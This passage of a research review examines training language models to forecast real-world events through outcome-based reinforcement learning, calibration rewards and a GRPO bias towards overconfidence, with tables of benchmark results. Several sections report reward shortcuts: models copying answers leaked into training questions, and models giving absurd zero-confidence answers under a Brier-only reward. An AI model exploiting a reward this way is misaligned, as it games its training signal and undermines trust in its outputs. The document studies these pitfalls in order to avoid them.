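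Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth nine months of model progress, but this estimate comes from a single season, so it can't settle the question either. A better test would vary both the model and the scaffold and give every version the same budget, because a scaffold uses far more computation than a single answer. Running BLF on 400 questions cost about $250, which could instead have paid for a stronger model or more reasoning. Few studies allow that comparison. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of benchmark papers, which found that none of the eight papers that tested agents reported the cost of running their forecasts.

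## Experiments that train models on the outcomes of real events

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model's forecasts according to what happened. Unlike a scaffold, it changes the model itself. In several experiments, small or medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and train, forecast about as well after this training as much larger models that had not received it. It is less clear whether the training would improve a leading commercial model, because nobody appears to have published an experiment testing this.

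### How news becomes training questions

These experiments use events that happened after the model's training data ends. The outcomes are not in that data, but researchers can already look them up, so they can train the model on thousands of events in a few days instead of waiting months for results.

Prediction markets supply some questions, but people have to write them, and most ask only for a yes or a no. A model that guesses on such questions is often right, so training often rewards bad reasoning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes a way to generate questions from news whose answers are names or places. One example asks whom Ukraine's parliament will choose as prime minister in July 2025. The process has five steps:

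1. Software takes 248,321 articles by five news outlets from an archive of monthly snapshots. Publishers can't revise the archived copies later.
2. One model, DeepSeek-v3, writes three questions from each article, about 745,000 in all. Each comes with background, the answer and a rule for deciding it.
3. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rejects questions that the article does not clearly answer or that do not look ahead, which leaves about 295,000. It then keeps the best question from each article, about 157,000.
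4. The second model looks for hints that give away the answer and rewrites them. Software discards any question that still contains its answer.
5. The researchers remove questions with numerical answers and those about events before 2024, leaving 52,183.

As a check, the researchers gave another model the questions together with their source articles. It answered 95% correctly, so the articles support nearly all of the recorded answers.

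### Why leaked answers ruin the training

Before the fourth step, more than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, even though the instructions forbade this. Suppose the background to the Ukrainian question mentioned Yulia Svyrydenko's new cabinet. A model that copied her name would get the full reward, and might score higher than one that carefully weighed the candidates. Training would then reinforce copying, which doesn't help when nobody knows the answer yet.

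The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on three versions of the data. It became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, but improved after training on 30,000 questions from which they had removed leaked answers. It improved most after training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter. A later version of the paper, *Curating the Future* (2026), attributes the harm from unfiltered questions to shortcuts of this kind.

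A question can still hint at its answer after the answer is removed from the text, because the model that generates the question was given the outcome. For example, an article about a minister's resignation might lead to the question "Will the minister resign?", but there would be no such article in a month when the minister stayed in office. If many yes-or-no questions were generated this way, a model trained on them could learn to answer "yes" too often.

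*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) generated its questions only from news published before a cutoff date, so their wording could not reveal the outcomes. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later news to establish what had happened. Gemini sometimes makes mistakes, which adds noise to the rewards.

The events must also have happened after the model's training data ends. Qwen3's developer has not said when that is, and Qwen3's own answers are usually October 2023 or June 2024. The 52,183 questions start in January 2024, so training may sometimes have rewarded memory instead of judgement. Each new model has more recent training data, which makes old questions unusable. A ministry that trained its own forecaster would need new questions and another round of training each time it changed models.

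### Learning from a single outcome

During training, the model usually makes between 4 and 16 forecasts for each question, each with its own reasoning. Software scores the forecasts and adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind the better-than-average ones more likely. If the model gives an event chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens, the Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, with an average of 0.30. Training reinforces the 60% and 80% forecasts and discourages the other two.

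But 40% may have been the best estimate anyone could have made. Unlike a correct answer to a maths problem, a good forecast often scores worse than a lucky one, and luck averages out only over many questions.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to measure this problem using school maths questions with answers between 25 and 75. Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and drew a random "yes" or "no" from it. After training on 512 questions, a small model rewarded for closeness to the true answers got about 75% right. A model rewarded on the random outcomes got about 65%, no better than one rewarded only for using the right format (67.5%). Levy has since said that a flaw other researchers later found in the training method weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training. Even so, a few hundred outcomes are probably too few, and the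 more successful studies used thousands.

Another way to reduce the noise is to reward forecasts for being close to market prices, which depend much less on luck than outcomes do. In a follow-up post, *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, Levy reports that this quickly improves forecasts for heavily traded markets but transfers poorly to other questions. People write a lot about popular markets, so the model may learn to find other people's forecasts. That skill would be little help in forecasting a country's food prices, which few people bet on.

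### Small trained models against larger untrained ones

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and about 100,000 generated ones. The prompts for the Polymarket questions included news headlines from before the forecast date. The model saw the questions in date order, and saw each only once because repeating questions led it to memorise the outcomes. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question was settled.

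Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 (lower is better). OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202 and the market price scored 0.151. Training therefore closed about two-fifths of the small model's gap to the market. The lead over o1 was statistically significant, but it came from averaging seven forecasts. A second trained model, without averaging, scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not significant.

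The researchers also simulated buying or selling one share in every market. The trained model made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets, and o1 made $39. The original model also made a profit, even though its forecasts were much worse than the market's. This could happen if its mistakes differed from the market's, but the recorded prices may also have been too out of date for anyone to trade at them.

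*Future-as-Label* used a larger model and fewer questions. After training on 5,120 generated questions, Qwen3-32B had a better Brier score than Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters but did not get this training. It scored better both on 500 new generated questions (0.198 against 0.226) and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus (0.179 against 0.211). Taking the median of seven forecasts from the 32B model before training barely helped.

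Much of the gain was in calibration. The reliability part of the Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the expected calibration error (ECE), so the published figures give a rough minimum for how much ideal recalibration would have improved each model. These are the results on the Metaculus questions:

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Brier score after the minimum correction |
|---|---|---|---|
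| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.191 | 0.211 | 0.175 |

This correction shrinks the trained model's lead over the large model from 0.032 to 0.006. A formula fitted to past questions would correct less than an ideal one. But the large model's main weakness seems to have been how it stated its probabilities, and a developer can often improve that without training.

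OpenForecaster 8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the 52,183 questions generated from news and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each prompt included up to five short passages of news. Its developers tested the model on 302 questions from May to August 2025, based on news from outlets they had not used for training.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open model about fifteen times its size. OpenForecaster named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B but less often than some other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, a benchmark of questions about future events, it was the most accurate model tested. On Metaculus questions, it improved but still did worse than a few larger models.

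The type of training question mattered. In a separate test, training only on questions with names or places as answers did not improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. The ministry would therefore probably need to train a model on questions similar to the ones it wants to ask.

### Training with and without good research

The forecasting company Mantic tested how much the effect of training depends on the evidence a model receives. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes how Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions about whether something would happen by a certain date. Mantic's search agents had already collected and summarised news for each question.

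The model also had tools for building a forecast out of scenarios. For example, to forecast whether there will be a ceasefire by June, it might estimate a 60% chance that peace talks go well and a 40% chance that they fail. It might then put the chance of a ceasefire at 50% if the talks go well and 5% if they fail. The tools would combine these estimates into a forecast of 32%.

Mantic used Metaculus's baseline score, a log score rescaled so that always saying 50% earns 0 and always giving the actual outcome 100% earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. The geometric average of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened rose from about 65% to 69%. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also reports gains from training gpt-oss-120b on news events with most of the five rewards it compares.

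When Mantic trained the same model without its research and tools, the score rose by 3 points instead of 7 and never reached 38.6, the score of the untrained model that had them. Research and tools therefore helped the untrained model more than training did, and combining them with training helped most. Mantic added research and tools together, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

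A weakness of Mantic's experiment is that its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, within the period its training questions covered (August 2024 to December 2025). The model had not seen the test questions themselves, but it may have learned from related events, including some that happened after the events it was tested on. Turtel and colleagues ruled this out in both of their studies by testing only on events that happened after those used in training.

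### Training a model to find its own evidence

Mantic's model learned to use research but not to do the research itself. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues published AlphaBet, a system in which one model learns to do both. For each forecast, the model can search a news archive, read articles and run calculations. It can see only articles dated no later than the forecast.

The researchers started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events from after its release. They tested it on 230 events from March to May 2026, with forecasts on several dates for each. Most questions had more than two possible answers, with an average of about eight. The Brier scores add up the squared errors over all of each question's possible answers, so they are much higher than those for yes-or-no questions.

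| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Most likely answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every answer | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air with Murphy's scaffold, untrained | 0.671 | 45.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.656 | 47.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% |
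| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% |

Training almost closed the gap between GLM-4.5-Air and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both scores are uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction, which is too much to tell which model is better on this test. On 343 questions from FutureX, where lower scores are better, training improved GLM-4.5-Air's score from 0.612 to 0.528, still slightly worse than Claude's 0.497.

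The trained model was still well behind the market. The probability it gave the actual outcome was about a third lower than the market's, again using a geometric average. Before training, its probability was about half the market's, no better by this measure than giving every answer an equal chance. Claude's was about 30% lower than the market's.

Murphy's scaffold, BLF, achieved more than half of the improvement in Brier score without any training. BLF averaged four forecasts, while Ye and colleagues scored the trained model's forecasts one at a time, so the advantage of training over the scaffold may be larger than the difference in scores. They did not test training and the scaffold together.

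Training on forecasts made on several dates before each event worked much better than training on one date per event. Forecasts made a month before an election and the day before it share an outcome but draw on different evidence, so the model can learn more from each event. Using several dates improved Brier scores by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made within three days of the result. Half of the test forecasts were made six days or less before the result, so the study provides little evidence about forecasts made a year ahead.

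The training used 128 Nvidia H200 chips for about 62 hours, with 8 more running the news search, for a total of about 8,400 chip-hours. A ministry could rent that much computing power, but it would also need people who know how to run the training.

### Better searching and better reporting

To find out what GLM-4.5-Air had learned, Ye and colleagues saved the articles it found before and after training. They then asked four models to forecast from each set without searching further. In this table, differences between columns show how useful the articles were, and differences between rows show how well each model used them.

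| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The articles found after training improved every model's score by 0.011 to 0.016, so they were more useful in general, not just to the trained model. Given the same articles, the trained model scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than the untrained one. Training therefore reduced the loss from turning evidence into a poor probability (the reporting gap) about four times as much as the loss from missing evidence (the information gap).

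Evidence still mattered, since having the original articles instead of none improved scores by about 0.10 to 0.12, far more than training did. The untrained model could already find most of the useful evidence, so better searching had less to add. The archive also contained only English-language news. Training might improve search more where the best evidence is harder to find, such as in government statistics or local newspapers.

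Even without articles, training improved the score by 0.035, more than half of the reporting gain. In that test, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than if it had given every answer an equal chance. The trained model scored 0.765, about the same as equal chances, so some of what it learned was not to be confident without evidence.

The two gains add up to about 0.074, less than the full improvement of 0.105. Part of the rest may come from answers that the software could not read. The main test scored these as the worst possible forecast (a score of 2), while the article test treated them as forecasts of equal chances. If 2% of the untrained model's answers were unreadable, they would account for about 0.026 of the difference. That part of the improvement would come from the model learning to answer properly, which is useful but is not better judgement.

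In a second study from October 2026, *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model to search. They used 2,113 Polymarket questions and a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. They report that it did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 yes-or-no questions, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. But both models did worse than always saying 50%, which would have scored 0.250, and much worse than the market price, which scored 0.189.

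The questions were hard because the researchers had removed those whose outcome was nearly certain according to the market. Their filter against leaks may also have blocked too much useful evidence. In one published example, the model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, and the model based its 20% forecast largely on news from 2024 and earlier.

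The training did reduce the model's expected calibration error, from 0.185 to 0.128, and it raised the share of questions the model answered from 79% to nearly 100%. But showing models the market price improved their Brier scores by 0.04 to 0.075, which Afifi and colleagues note is several times the size of any training effect they measured.

### When the training made forecasts worse

Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's recipe, using 52,183 new questions they generated the same way. On the Polymarket events, the model's Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, although it picked the right answer slightly more often. On FutureX, its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583.

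Ye and colleagues attribute the result to OpenForecaster's training recipe, which supplies the news in advance, so the model never practises searching. In the test, the model had to find its own articles, and it used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training. It may have become better at using evidence while collecting less of it.

The scoring probably contributed too. OpenForecaster learns to give one answer and a confidence, so Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other options. If a model gave one of eight candidates a 50% chance and a second 40%, this rule would reduce the second candidate's chance to about 7%. The result is weak evidence against the recipe on the kind of question it was designed for, but it shows that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

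### How far to trust these results

Nearly all of these results come from backtests. The better studies limited leakage by using fixed archives and events from after the model's release, but a backtest can't show how a trained model would do in a live tournament. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody had tested OpenForecaster's approach in expert tournaments or with real money.

There have been a few small live tests. *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting* describes a bot that entered a Metaculus contest in autumn 2025, using a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained on 344 forecasting questions at a cost of $1,670. Over 35 live questions, the bot averaged 3.2 points, while Metaculus's simple bot with the ordinary o4-mini averaged 4.2. The trained bot did better on the nine numerical questions and worse on the 26 yes-or-no ones.

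One of the trained bot's worst forecasts was about whether Metaculus users would raise their estimate of the chance that a US tax credit would start to require domestic materials. The bot found several law firms that agreed a new law already required them, and gave a 74% chance that the estimate would rise above 5.7%. The ordinary bot gave 15%, and the estimate did not rise above 5.7%. The trained bot had relied on the legal facts, but the outcome depended on whether other forecasters would notice them within two weeks. The contest can't show whether training helped or hurt, because it had so few questions and each bot used a different scaffold.

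Levy's follow-up had more encouraging results. After training with search and other tools, an open DeepSeek model beat much larger commercial models in a backtest of 100 Metaculus questions. One version of the model won a few hundred dollars in live Metaculus contests in March 2026. But Levy says it does not yet match the best systems, which combine heavy scaffolding with forecasts from several models.

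Several of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the results. Mantic is a forecasting company, and Thinking Machines, which published Mantic's post, provides the training service Mantic used. Both studies led by Turtel came from Lightning Rod Labs, whose system generates training questions, and Afifi works for the company Future Principle. Researchers at universities and public institutes also found gains, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the whole effect. It may have more influence on which rivals the company researchers chose for comparison and how they described a near tie.

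Those comparison models were rarely the strongest available. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost a year old when Afifi and colleagues published their comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had never been Anthropic's best model, was about eight months old when Ye and colleagues published theirs. There is a good reason to use older models, since a backtest is fair only if their training data ends before the test events. But a ministry choosing today would compare a model trained on outcomes with newer ones.

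### Whether training would help a leading model

Training could improve forecasts by teaching a skill that even the best models lack, in which case a leading model would benefit too. Or it could mainly correct faults that leading models no longer have, such as unreadable answers and extreme overconfidence.

Much of the evidence fits the second explanation. The models with the largest gains often started from a very low level. Before training, Qwen3-32B's Brier score on Metaculus questions was about what a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, and GLM-4.5-Air's log score was no better than it would have been if the model had given every answer an equal probability. For a thesis, Levy trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to match market prices. The smallest started furthest behind and gained the most, and all three finished at about the same level.

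Those three models were then closer to the market than the untrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but all the models had seen only short summaries of the news. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the trained models. Short summaries may hide a strong model's advantage because they give it little to use. Mantic's model also stopped improving at about Gemini 3 Pro's level, perhaps because both models had already got as much as they could from the research Mantic gave them.

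In AlphaBet's article test, replacing the model helped more than training it. With the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before training, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.079 better than the untrained GLM-4.5-Air, while training improved GLM-4.5-Air by 0.060. Some of GPT-5.6 Terra's advantage may come from more recent knowledge, since its training data ends in February 2026.

There are also reasons to think a leading model would gain from this training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far behind the market in Ye and colleagues' test, so it had plenty of room to improve. Mantic found that its trained model made different mistakes from the leading ones. The best combination of five forecasts took two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Mantic chose this combination using the test questions, which exaggerates its benefit. Still, a model that had only learned to imitate Gemini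 would have added little.

Researchers could settle the question by training a weaker and a stronger model on the same forecasting questions, with the same tools, and checking whether the stronger one stays ahead. Mantic has said it may next train Kimi K2.5, which was a better forecaster than gpt-oss-120b before any such training. If Kimi gained another 7 points, that would be good evidence that training adds something that general capability does not.

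Until then, Metaculus's estimate of model progress gives a rough idea of what the ministry would gain by training its own model. Mantic's 7-point improvement is equivalent to about 5 points on Metaculus's skill scale, and leading models improve by that much in five or six months. The ministry could get a similar improvement by waiting, unless it had to run a smaller model on its own computers to keep its data private.

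A lower cost per forecast could also justify training. Afifi and colleagues estimate that their model costs about 1 cent per question, compared with 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is trivial for a few forecasts a week, but a ministry that made 100,000 a year, updating its price forecasts for every product and district, would save about $23,000.

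## How the reward used in training changes calibration

In reinforcement learning, the choice of reward strongly affects calibration. Models rewarded only for correct answers tend to become almost certain of every answer. Adding a reward term that scores their stated confidence largely corrects this on the subject they were trained on, with little loss of accuracy. However, a common step in the training algorithm can make forecasts overconfident even when the reward is well chosen.

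### Why rewarding only correct answers leads to overconfidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This reward encourages a model to guess, as do benchmarks that score answers the same way. Any confidence the model states doesn't affect the reward, so training does nothing to make that confidence accurate.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misstated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives:

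Reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second term is the Brier score. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer given with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer given with no confidence earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, then on average:

Expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

Whatever answer the model gives, it does best by stating its true chance of being right, p, which earns an average reward of p². This reward rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.09.

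Without the correctness term, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, found that training on the Brier penalty alone cut the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 37.2% to 13.1% on questions like those in its training. The trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.060, the lowest of the methods they compared on those questions. RLCR raised accuracy to 43.3%, with an ECE of 0.072.

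The log score can't simply replace the Brier score in this formula, because its penalties have no upper limit. By the same calculation, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn more under the log score than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

### Accuracy and calibration before and after training

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained other copies on 15,000 maths problems.

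| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Maths: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Rewarding only correct answers reduced the ECE, but this was because accuracy rose. On HotpotQA, the ECE of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model always claimed 100% confidence. The AUROC of 0.50 means that the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

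The model trained with RLCR had almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA as the other model, but less than a tenth of the calibration error. Both models started from the same base and trained on the same questions, so greater capability can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that calibration depends on what the training rewards, although it comes from one small base model.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 without this analysis, while the model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.34 even with it.

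A developer who has already trained a model for correctness can get much of the benefit by training a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. When Damani and colleagues did this, the ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.07. The drawback is having to run two models for every question.

### Making the model attempt hard questions

The RLCR reward gives a model little incentive to attempt hard questions. If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is its chance of being right. Raising p from zero to 5% therefore adds only 0.0025 to the expected reward, while raising it from 60% to 65% adds 0.0625.

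*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, the OpenForecaster paper, reports this problem on questions whose answers are names or places. It calls the reward a Brier score, but the reward is the same as RLCR's. The model trained on it answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time.

The developers then added another point for a correct answer. If the model honestly reports a probability p of being right, its answer now earns p + p² on average. An answer with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.0525, 21 times as much as before. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers and accuracy rose, while the Brier score stayed about the same. The extra guesses matter because training can reinforce a good guess only if the model makes it.

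A model can't avoid answering a yes-or-no question in this way, because the probability is itself the answer. OpenForecaster's developers used a plain Brier reward for these questions. A ministry would need the extra point only for open-ended questions, such as which country will restrict wheat exports next.

Yang and colleagues encouraged attempts differently, by adding a bonus when the model solves a question it had always failed before training and a penalty when it fails one it had always solved. Llama-3.2-3B reached 49.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 43.3% for RLCR, but its calibration error (ECE) was also higher, at 0.142 compared with 0.072. This may be partly because the method only checks whether confidence is above 5 on a scale of 1 to 10. A right answer gets the same reward at a confidence of 6 as at 10, so the model has no incentive to distinguish a 60% chance from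 a 95% chance, which would be a serious weakness in a forecaster.

All these methods combine correctness and confidence into one reward for the whole response. If two responses reach the right answer by equally good reasoning, but one states 50% confidence and the other 90%, RLCR gives them rewards of 0.75 and 0.99. Training then favours the second response's reasoning as well as its confidence. A 2026 method called DCPO, which Sarfati and colleagues describe, avoids this by using separate training signals for the reasoning and the stated confidence. Its developers separated them because they believed that improving accuracy can conflict with improving calibration when both depend on one reward.

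### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. "Policy" is the technical term for how a model chooses its responses. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. How strongly it does so depends on each response's advantage, which GRPO calculates by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

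Advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal.

Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average reward does not distort the training and only makes the expected change to the model slightly smaller, by one-sixteenth in a group of 16. On a maths problem with a fixed answer, dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes how much weight the problem gets relative to others. But a future event could turn out either way, and the standard deviation of the rewards depends on the outcome.

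Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 75% and 85%. Both are off by five percentage points, so training should favour neither. The table shows how much more reward the 85% forecast receives than the 75% forecast when the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better.

| | If the event happens | If it does not | On average |
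|---|---|---|---|
| Before dividing | +0.04 | −0.16 | 0 |
| After dividing | +2 | −2 | +1.2 |

The 85% forecast's reward is usually slightly higher than the other forecast's and occasionally much lower, and before the division these differences cancel out on average. With only two forecasts, the standard deviation is half the gap between their rewards, so dividing by it makes every gap equal to 2. This removes the extra penalty for a confident mistake, so the more extreme forecast gets the higher average reward.

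### Why the forecasts keep becoming more extreme

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first explained this bias for events with two possible outcomes. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of outcomes. They show that the division makes training push the model towards a distorted target instead of the true probabilities:

Target probability of outcome k ∝ true probability of k / (σₖ + ε)

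Here σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's forecasts would receive if outcome k happened. The target equals the true probabilities only if σₖ is the same for every outcome.

For a yes-or-no question, the size of the distortion follows from this formula. Suppose the model's forecasts cluster around m, with a small standard deviation s. If the event happens, a forecast of r earns −(1 − r)², which changes by about 2(1 − m) for each unit of change in r. If it doesn't happen, the forecast earns −r², which changes by about 2m. The two standard deviations are therefore:

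σ(yes) ≈ 2(1 − m)s

σ(no) ≈ 2ms

Dividing the probability of each outcome by its standard deviation, and leaving out ε, gives:

Target odds = true odds × m / (1 − m)

The target odds are therefore the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current forecast. If the true probability and the forecast are both 80%, each has odds of 4 to 1, so the target odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. Training would push the model away from a correct forecast. Once its forecasts reach 94%, the target becomes 64 to 1, or about 98.5%, and it keeps rising.

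By this rule, the predicted probability of an event ends up near 100% if the event is more likely than not, and near 0% if it is less likely. The prediction for an event with a 55% chance would reach the same extreme as the prediction for one with a 95% chance, only more slowly. The log score leads to the same rule, so choosing a different proper score would not help.

The rule assumes that the forecasts are close together, that the group is large, and that ε is zero. Ye and colleagues' proof also assumes that every forecast in a group uses the same evidence, but in their training each forecast followed a separate search. A large ε would bring the target back to the true probability, but they used one millionth. With three or more outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

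### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested the bias on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With standard GRPO, the model stated 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above it, the most extreme values available. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75% either way, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

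Bereket and Leskovec also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect the activity of other genes in a cell, using results from real experiments. With standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, the ECE was 0.292 and accuracy was 67%. Without the division, the ECE was 0.036 and accuracy was 68%. Two other training algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation had an ECE of about 0.04. The standard GRPO run continued well after its reward on validation questions had begun to fall, so a developer who stopped earlier would probably see a lower ECE.

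Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison on the forecasting agent AlphaBet. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, once with a Brier reward and once with a log reward. These are the results for 3,188 forecasts of real events at the same point in training:

| Reward | Division | Brier score (lower is better) | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 3 |
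| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 13 |

With the division, both trained models scored worse than the untrained model, which scored 0.731. The comparison is cleaner for the log reward, because about half of the gap with the Brier reward comes from unusable answers, which are scored as the worst possible forecast.

When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that both models answered usably, accuracy did not differ significantly for either reward. Most of the harm was to calibration, and resolution changed much less. The models trained with the division were more confident but not right more often. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

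Damani and colleagues, Turtel and colleagues, and OpenForecaster's developers all left out the division, so this bias does not affect their main results. The division is part of standard GRPO, so a ministry training its own forecaster would need to check this setting.

### Whether calibration carries over to other subjects

Damani and colleagues tested each trained model on subjects outside its training, including trivia, science and everyday reasoning. They used six tests for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models.

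| Training | HotpotQA models: accuracy | ECE | Maths models: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse on unfamiliar subjects, even though accuracy rose slightly. RLCR roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE), but at 0.21 it was still seven times the 0.03 that the same model achieved on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar subjects, the model also gave conflicting answers to the same question in different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

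*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training OpenForecaster on forecasts also improved its calibration on tests that don't involve predicting the future. These were SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which contain difficult exam questions. The model's developers suggest using the improved calibration to reduce false claims, for example by replacing answers below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

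Training had more mixed effects on long-range forecasts. The developers checked whether the model's probabilities for events up to 2028 were consistent with one another. Most kinds of inconsistency became less serious after training, but violations of one important rule, that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening should add up to 100%, grew by 46% by one measure. A ministry could check for this by asking the model both how likely an event is to happen and how likely it is not to happen.

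In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to produce random outputs with the right frequencies. This is a different sense of calibration, because it doesn't require a model to judge how likely its answers are to be right. The training requests, such as "generate one random number from a normal distribution", used 24 families of probability distributions.

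On 12 families that were not in the training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. The training also made answers to ordinary requests, such as naming a random city, more varied. Across 100 attempts at each request, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B, and it rose significantly for 8 of the 12 models. Better random sampling could help a forecasting system that writes many scenarios and counts the outcomes, but it doesn't show that a model's stated confidence would improve.

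The training also substantially lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. A combined score on five general tests fell for most of the smaller models but rose for some larger ones, including Qwen3-14B. For GPT-OSS-20B, it dropped from 0.46 to 0.33 with one version of the method. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without any reasoning may have made the models reason less.

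Damani and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained a maths model to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty before applying RLCR. On other subjects, the model's ECE improved from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. In both studies, the loss came with training on a narrow set of example texts. RLCR alone did not reduce accuracy on other subjects below the untrained model's.

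### Better probabilities inside the model

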